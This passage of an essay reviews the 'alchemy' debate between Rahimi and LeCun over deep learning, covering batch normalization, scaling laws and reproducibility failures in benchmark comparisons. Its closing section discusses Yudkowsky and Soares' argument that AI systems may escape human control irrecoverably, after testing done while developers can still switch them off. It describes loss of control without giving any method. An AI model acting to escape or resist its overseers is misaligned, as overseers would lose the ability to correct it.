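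The observation is sound, but selection is only part of the explanation. *A Toy Model*, Roger Grosse's notes for a 2021 course at the University of Toronto, gives an example that involves no selection. Suppose every input feature is a noisy measurement of the same hidden quantity, and the task is to predict that quantity with ordinary linear regression. The features mostly vary together, and this shared variation is the signal. Gradient descent learns it quickly and fits the noise in the other directions only much later. Transforming the inputs first so that they vary equally in all directions makes the training error fall much faster, but this happens because the model fits the noise sooner, which makes its predictions worse.

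Gradient descent therefore learns strong patterns first, at least in simple cases, which is useful. The slow directions that Rahimi presented as a defect can protect a network from noise. This behavior was not a mystery in 2017. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had already solved the training equations for deep linear networks under special starting conditions. They found that the error plateaued for long periods and then dropped rapidly as the network learned one singular value after another, largest first.

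*On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018) reports that adding linear layers, which do not let a model represent anything new, made gradient descent much faster on some regression problems. In some experiments, adding these layers sped up training more than two well-known acceleration methods did. These results favor LeCun's trust in gradient descent over Rahimi's suspicion of it, although they came from the kind of toy models and short proofs Rahimi had asked for.

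### Batch normalization as a test case

Batch normalization is the best test of whether simple experiments are worth the trouble, because Rahimi picked it as his example of a technique that everyone uses and nobody understands. For each unit in a layer, it looks at the unit's values $x$ over a small batch of training examples and computes

$$\hat x=\frac{x-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},\qquad y=\gamma\hat x+\beta,$$

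where the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier with 14 times fewer training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy's main explanation for why batch normalization works was that it reduces "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of signals inside a network as its weights change. Each layer learns from the output of earlier layers, which are also learning, so it has to keep adjusting to new inputs. Normalization was supposed to keep those inputs steadier. Rahimi asked whether anyone had evidence that the technique reduces this shift, or that reducing it speeds up training, and said that "we know almost nothing" about batch normalization. On stage, he left out a sentence saying that it "works amazingly well in practice".

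Five months later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues answered him with experiments in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They cited the talk and thanked Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft. They trained a standard image network with and without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. With batch normalization, the network trained much faster and reached 83% accuracy, compared with 80% without it. Yet the distributions of the signals were about equally stable in both versions.

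They then deliberately reintroduced the shift by adding random noise after each normalization layer, with a mean and spread that changed at every training step. This network's signals were less stable than those in the network without batch normalization, but it trained almost as well as the normalized network without noise. When they added the same amount of noise to the network without batch normalization, it did not train at all.

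Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition of the shift that more directly reflects how changes in earlier layers affect a layer's training. They computed the gradient for a layer's weights, updated all the earlier layers, computed the gradient again and measured the difference. Batch normalization often made this difference larger. The contrast was sharpest in a deeper version of Rahimi's demonstration, a 25-layer linear network trained to imitate a random matrix. The gradient barely changed without batch normalization, while the two gradients were almost unrelated with it, yet the normalized network trained far better.

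Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the error surface smoother. When they moved along the direction of the gradient, the gradient itself changed much less in normalized networks, by close to a factor of 100 early in training. A gradient that stays accurate over a longer distance allows larger steps. They supported this with a theorem about one unit. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the unit's outputs over a batch of $m$ examples, $\hat g$ the same gradient after adding batch normalization, $\hat y$ the normalized outputs and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the original ones. Then

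$$\|\hat g\|^2\le\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|g\|^2-\frac1m\langle\mathbf 1,g\rangle^2-\frac1m\langle g,\hat y\rangle^2\right).$$

The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would shift all the outputs equally or stretch them about their mean, changes that normalization cancels anyway. The bound guarantees a gentler slope only if $\gamma$ is not too large compared with $\sigma$, and they report that $\sigma$ tends to be large in practice.

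This was a clear success for Rahimi's program. A few controlled experiments, without new mathematics, undermined an explanation that most of the field had accepted for three years. It was also a fair example of LeCun's pattern, since the technique had been useful throughout those years and other normalization schemes that Santurkar and colleagues tried worked about as well.

Smoothness is only part of the explanation. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts the evidence against internal covariate shift but attributes the speed to the way normalization separates the length of a unit's weight vector from its direction. An algorithm that trains the two separately converges provably faster on some problems.

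Grosse (2021), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay*, goes further and defends much of the original explanation. If the signals entering a layer have an average far from zero, the error surface is much steeper in a few directions than in the rest. Training must then take steps small enough for the steep directions, which makes progress slow in the others. Grosse thinks batch normalization fixes this, but that each normalization layer corrects the signals from the layer before. This would explain why the added noise did so little harm, since the next normalization layer removes any shift that is the same for every example in a batch. Grosse's argument uses a simplified version of the noise, and Grosse knew of no published test of it.

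Batch normalization also automatically shrinks the effective step size during training, which its inventors did not discuss. Doubling all the weights that feed a unit leaves its output unchanged, so the gradient is always at right angles to the weight vector. Every step therefore makes the vector a little longer, and a longer vector turns less at the next step.

Grosse compares asking why batch normalization helps to asking an organic chemist what nitrogen does, because batch normalization does several things, and which of them matters depends on the network. Grosse also points out that the principle of centering signals goes back to a 1991 paper by LeCun and colleagues and a 1998 tutorial by LeCun. Ioffe and Szegedy had cited LeCun's 1998 work for it. LeCun could therefore have replied that the talk's main example of alchemy rested partly on his own published analysis, which would have been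 a stronger argument than his steam engine example.

### What theory could predict by 2026

Six years after the talk, researchers still disagreed about how well deep learning was understood. In a survey by Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023), *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Zachary Lipton said that theory had not even caught up with the deep learning of 2014. Andrew Gordon Wilson answered that the "real crisis is a failure to acknowledge progress".

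Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the most confident case for progress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They expect a "learning mechanics", a theory that predicts averages and other large-scale quantities, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They agree with LeCun that technology has often come before theory, and use steam engines and airplanes as examples. But they also write, more than eight years after Rahimi made a similar complaint, that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

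Much of the progress came from studying networks as their layers become infinitely wide. Their behavior in this limit depends on how one scales the weights. With the traditional scaling, which Simon and colleagues call LeCun initialization, each weight hardly changes during training, but together these small changes alter the output substantially. Such a "lazy" network is a kernel machine with fixed features, closely related to Rahimi and Recht's random features. Theorists can predict its test error accurately, but it often needs far more examples than a real network. If one makes the output layer's weights smaller as the width grows, the weights have to change more to compensate, and the network learns its own features.

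This history partly supports both men. LeCun was right that a theory of fixed features would miss what makes deep networks good. But theorists started with the case they could solve, found out exactly what it lacked and moved on to a better one, which is how Barak had said one should use a street light. Their work also lets engineers tune the step size on a small network and predict how the best value will change for a large one, where each trial is expensive.

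Scaling laws are more useful still, and nobody derived them from first principles before using them. Researchers found by experiment that a network's final error falls roughly as a power of the computing effort $C$ put into training,

$$\text{error}\propto C^{-\alpha},$$

with similar laws for the amount of data and the number of weights. Each tenfold increase in computing then cuts the error by the same fraction, so a company can estimate the result of a very expensive run from several cheap ones. The laws hold over many orders of magnitude, though researchers still revise their exact form. They are a good example of what the addendum meant by rigor, which was mainly careful experiment, and they also fit LeCun's warning that neural networks might never have simple theorems of their own.

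Experiments have also changed how researchers understand gradient descent. On a simple bowl-shaped surface, the method diverges if the step size times the curvature exceeds 2. In many deep networks, the curvature rises during training until this product is about 2 and then hovers there, while the error keeps falling over the longer run. Researchers call this the edge of stability. The older convergence theory did not predict it, so LeCun was right not to let that theory decide which methods to use, but researchers needed careful measurements to discover how the method actually behaves.

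Timothy Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, counts the infinite-width results and scaling laws as predictive successes, but also lists gaps. Researchers can't reliably tell in advance when a network will work well on new inputs, or even which inputs are too different from its training data. They also can't fully predict or prevent the tiny changes to an image that make a classifier confidently wrong. The width results predict how a good step size changes with the size of a network, but people still find many other settings by searching, and which of two algorithms performs better can depend on how well each was tuned.

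Nguyen also considers whether "alchemy" is a fair word, since medicine and neuroscience have incomplete theories too and nobody calls them alchemy. Nguyen thinks machine learning differs because doctors and chemists usually know at which level to look for a cause. When a neural network behaves oddly, the cause could be a few of its units, the training method, the data or a combination, and the features it has learned rarely correspond to anything a person would recognize.

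These gaps matter most for the uses Rahimi worried about. A scaling law predicts average error over a large collection of examples, but a hospital also needs to know for which patients the system will make errors, and on that question the evidence still favors Rahimi.

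## The evidence from research practice, and how others took sides

Rahimi and Recht had also complained that researchers were chasing benchmark scores instead of running proper experiments. This is easier to check than a claim about why networks train, because researchers can rerun a published comparison of two methods more carefully and see whether the same method wins. Several groups did this in the months before the talk and often found that the original winner no longer came out ahead.

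### The first reactions

Huszár's view in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* came closest to matching this evidence. He thought LeCun had ended up arguing against points Rahimi hadn't made, but he agreed with LeCun that people may use a method before anyone has a theory of it. He did not accept careless testing, though, and wrote that "nobody should feel good about any paper where the evaluation is non-rigorous".

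His main worry was tuning. A neural network has settings that training does not adjust, called hyperparameters, such as the step size and the number of layers. Researchers try many combinations until something works, and then report the best result. Huszár compared this to multiple hypothesis testing, where someone who tests enough false ideas will eventually see one succeed by luck. Suppose a new trick does nothing, and a researcher tries it in 20 independent variations, each with a 5% chance of looking like a real improvement. The chance that at least one of them looks good is

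$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

When Huszár criticized a method called scheduled sampling, people answered that it had won a benchmark competition. Scheduled sampling is a way to train networks that write text one word at a time. Normally such a network learns to predict each word from the correct words before it, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Scheduled sampling prepares it for this by replacing some of the correct words with the network's own guesses. Huszár objected that this can reward the network for ignoring the earlier words. If those words are only guesses, they contain little information about the sentence the network is supposed to match, so it does best to pick words that are common at that position.

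Huszár got a similar answer when he criticized elastic weight consolidation, which helps a network learn a new task without forgetting an old one by penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. He argued that with more than two tasks, the penalties count the earliest data more than once. Reviewers replied that the method worked on real problems. Huszár thinks it is still a problem if a method works for reasons other than the ones its inventors gave. This seems right, since nobody then knows when it will stop working.

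LeCun had described how reviewers once dismissed neural networks because they lacked proofs. Huszár also argued that reviewers now dismissed ideas that lacked record scores. His example was the generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in 2014, which trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. He thought the original paper would have been unpublishable by 2017 because its pictures weren't pretty enough.

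Synced collected two calmer reactions. Yiran Chen of Duke University thought that LeCun had overreacted and that the two positions hardly conflicted, since Rahimi wanted better explanations and LeCun meant that deep learning can solve problems without them. Yuandong Tian, a research scientist at Facebook, saw the debate as a familiar academic quarrel between first principles and empiricism. Tian's description doesn't fit very well, because Rahimi had asked mainly for experiments. Chen's compromise works only if the field can tell which methods solve a problem, and Huszár doubted that it can.

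### Gains that disappeared under better testing

Rahimi returned to the subject in 2018 with three colleagues at Google, D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and Alex Wiltschko. In a short position paper, *Winner's Curse?*, they argued that the field's experimental standards might not have kept up with its pace. The title comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. Similarly, the method at the top of a benchmark table may owe its place partly to luck or extra tuning. The four drew on studies from 2017 that had rerun other people's comparisons.

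One of these was by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and researchers score it by its perplexity,

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A perplexity of 60 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. Melis and colleagues took the LSTM, a network design from 1997, and two designs from 2016 that had beaten it: the recurrent highway network and a design that a search program had found automatically. They let the same tuning software choose the settings for all three. These are the results on a standard set of newspaper text, for networks with 24 to 28 million weights:

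| Design | Best earlier result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network (2016) | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Automatically found design (2016) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Equal tuning moved the LSTM from last place to first. Melis and colleagues estimated that a difference of 1.0 was too large to be chance, so the LSTM really was ahead. They thought the most likely reason for the earlier ranking was that the inventors of the highway network had already tuned it heavily, as inventors almost inevitably do, while nobody had tuned the LSTM as thoroughly. They couldn't rule out that their own set-up favored the LSTM. On a third data set, of individual characters from Wikipedia, the LSTM did not beat the best published score, though they had trained for only about a tenth as long there. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported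 that a plain LSTM could beat the newer designs.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, an algorithm could appear to outperform itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running creature ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the groups differed so much that a standard test gave $p=0.0016$, a result chance should produce about once in 600 comparisons. But ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a small $p$ is less surprising if someone looks at several of them. The example therefore shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often. Even so, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson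 and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as they had themselves.

The choice of software also affected the results. Henderson and colleagues ran three published versions of one algorithm on the same task, with networks of the same shape, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher can much more easily claim progress by comparing a new method with the third version than with the first.

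*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven kinds of GAN on four sets of images, trying 100 random combinations of settings for each. It concluded that most kinds reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beats a version from the original 2014 paper. But the scores differed widely on some data sets. The score measures how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. On photographs of celebrities, the best newer variant scored 30 and the 2014 version 55, and reruns differed by only a few points. On handwritten digits, the same newer variant scored 20 and the 2014 version 7. The choice of GAN clearly mattered, but a researcher could make either one look better by choosing the data set.

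Lucic and colleagues also admitted that their metric can't detect memorization, since a program that stored the training images would get a perfect score. Huszár had complained about this gap in GAN research.

*Winner's Curse?* proposed fairly simple remedies. Researchers should tune old methods as thoroughly as new ones and test each change separately to see which ones help. They should also break down results by type of example, because a better average can hide worse performance on one group. This would help the hospital that needs to know which patients a system fails on. Each paper should also report at least one case where the new method does not do better.

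Tuning every method equally takes a lot of computation, though. Melis and colleagues' software needed about 1,500 trials to tune one network, and repeating Lucic and colleagues' experiments would take almost seven years on a single graphics chip. A graduate student would struggle to follow a strict tuning rule that Google could follow easily.

### Four bad habits

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, extended the criticism from how researchers test methods to how they write about them. The first of the four trends they described was presenting speculation as explanation, and their example was batch normalization. Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the internal shift their explanation relied on, but another paper from the same year called it "well known" that this shift makes deep networks hard to train.

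A second trend was failing to identify what caused an improvement, and they cited Melis and colleagues on this point. If a paper introduces five changes and only one of them helps, readers will copy all five.

They called the third trend "mathiness", meaning mathematics that impresses readers without clarifying anything. The paper that introduced the Adam optimizer included a proof that it converges on convex problems, although the paper focused mainly on non-convex ones, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. Lipton recalled that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations to get past reviewers. This partly supports LeCun, because it suggests that reviewers still favored theory and that authors were adding decorative mathematics to satisfy them.

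The last trend was misleading language. A well-known 2017 paper claimed "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. Lipton and Steinhardt objected that the program had done well only on test pictures from the same source as its training data, while a dermatologist has to handle whatever cases patients bring in.

They said they were not giving a balanced view or judging the overall quality of the field, and that in some respects, including reproducibility, standards were far higher than ten years earlier. They took examples from their own work and from established researchers they admired, to avoid harming students who couldn't easily answer back. They also quoted Drew McDermott, who scolded AI researchers in 1976 for lacking self-discipline. If people were already making this complaint then, it is weak evidence that machine learning had *become* alchemy by 2017.

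### How much the cases prove

Hand-picked cases can show that unreliable comparisons got past reviewers in some of the field's busiest areas, but not how common such comparisons were. A researcher who reruns a famous result and gets the same ranking has little to publish, so failures are easier to find. Melis et al. and Lucic et al. partly avoid this problem because they tested several leading methods at once instead of picking one that looked suspicious. To estimate the rate, someone would have to rerun experiments from randomly chosen papers.

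This evidence doesn't contradict most of LeCun's post. The cases have no bearing on whether theory usually comes after invention, and they don't suggest that neural networks work badly. The LSTM is a neural network, and with careful tuning it performed better than researchers had realized it could.

But LeCun had also defended inventing "new tricks" and warned against ignoring methods that "empirically work better". That defense depends on experiments that can distinguish a better method from a luckier one. For several years, language model researchers apparently couldn't make this distinction, and they worked on new designs when the old one mainly needed better settings.

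LeCun's favorite precedent, the steam engine, shows how engineers can manage without theory if they measure honestly. From 1811, mine owners in Cornwall published monthly reports of how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. Hardly any of the engineers would have read Carnot's theory of heat engines, but they could see from the reports which designs were better, and average efficiency more than doubled by the 1840s.

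### Workshops and reforms

On 22 February 2019 the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held a one-day workshop called "Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?". Sanjeev Arora, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton University, organized it and opened it by introducing the controversy. LeCun gave his lecture on the epistemology of deep learning. Neither Rahimi nor Recht gave a talk.

Several other speakers supported Rahimi's side. Lipton listed the field's failings again, but added that the tools had matured, experiments had become easier to reproduce and newcomers were more welcome. Joelle Pineau explained how small changes in procedure can upset results in reinforcement learning, and presented guidelines for more reliable work. She had co-written the Henderson study at McGill University, but by 2019 also had a post at Facebook, LeCun's company. Shai Shalev-Shwartz of the Hebrew University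 argued that researchers still did not understand deep learning's fundamental properties, and proposed studying simpler stand-ins for real networks and data, which was close to Rahimi's request for simple experiments. Michael Collins, of Google and Columbia University, described rapid progress in speech and language and the many questions it raised.

Conferences also began to respond. The NIPS workshop *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning* (2018) invited papers and aimed, among other things, to produce a record of practices the field should no longer accept. In 2019 the main conference introduced a reproducibility checklist developed by Pineau. The checklist could improve new papers but did not address flaws in those already published. *Position* (2025) criticized machine learning conferences for still having no official way to correct a flawed paper after publication, and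 proposed a special track for refutations.

### Philosophers and alignment researchers

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever took Rahimi's side for a reason of their own. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argue that machine learning is alchemy partly because its practitioners have no theory of what their systems' outputs mean. They imagine a bank customer, Lucie, whose mortgage application fails because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank can show her the network's roughly 150,000 connections and describe how it was trained, but neither explains what makes "550" a statement about her credit.

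Cappelen and Dever argue that the label programmers give a program's output can't settle on its own what the output means. Suppose a program examines moles for cancer, and a mischievous programmer changes the display so that it announces that the patient is guilty of murder instead of giving the chance of malignancy. The program would still detect cancer. They look for the meaning in a system's history and its relations to the world, much as some philosophers explain how human words get their meaning.

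This complaint differs from Rahimi's. A theory of what Lucie's score of 550 means would not explain why batch normalization speeds up training, and she might still lack that meaning even if researchers had a complete theory of training. It is unclear how much the bank needs either theory, since it can check whether people with low scores default more often. Lucie has more reason to care, because she wants to know why she was refused and what she could change. Cappelen and Dever concede that they have not refuted an engineer who says his systems keep improving and tells philosophers to go away.

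The exchange also came up in a discussion of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Under a forum post about the state of alignment research, one commenter reproduced LeCun's post in full and called it "quite insightful". The commenter took its lesson to be that researchers go wrong when they force reality into their existing models, and suggested singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning, as a modern example of following the evidence. Another reader objected that this theory had not grown out of deep learning. Singular learning theory is an odd example to attach to LeCun's argument, since he was defending work done without a theory.

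In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI companies are building software they don't understand, in a way closer to alchemy than to science (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). They think that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default (AI Frontiers, 2025, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*).

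Whether or not they had LeCun's post in mind, their argument counts against his use of history. In all his examples, engineers could work without the relevant theory because they could try again after a failure. After Ader's airplane crashed, others built better ones, and when boilers exploded, investigators examined the pieces. Engineers learned from these failures much of what theory had not yet supplied. If people lose control of an AI system and can't regain it, they won't be able to try again using what they learned.

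Testing a system beforehand helps only if the tests resemble the conditions in which it will be used. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below $3/n$, so a thousand clean tests make a rate above 0.3% unlikely. That calculation assumes the system will face the same kind of situation in use. But developers run their tests while they can still switch the system off, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear a failure that happens after developers have lost that ability.

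The usual reply is that reliability comes from building things and testing them. LeCun has argued that nobody could have worked out how to make passenger jets safe before the turbojet existed, and that engineers then made them safe through decades of refinement. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of the evidence readers should expect.

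That is a reasonable demand, although nobody could produce direct evidence of an unrecoverable failure in time to use it. The jet is also an analogy, and it assumes that early failures will be small enough to learn from, which the two sides dispute. Better evidence would be whether faults that developers fix in one generation of AI systems stay fixed in the next, more capable one. If they do, LeCun's precedents become more relevant, but if the fixes keep failing as the systems improve, it would be reckless to count on learning from the first serious accident.
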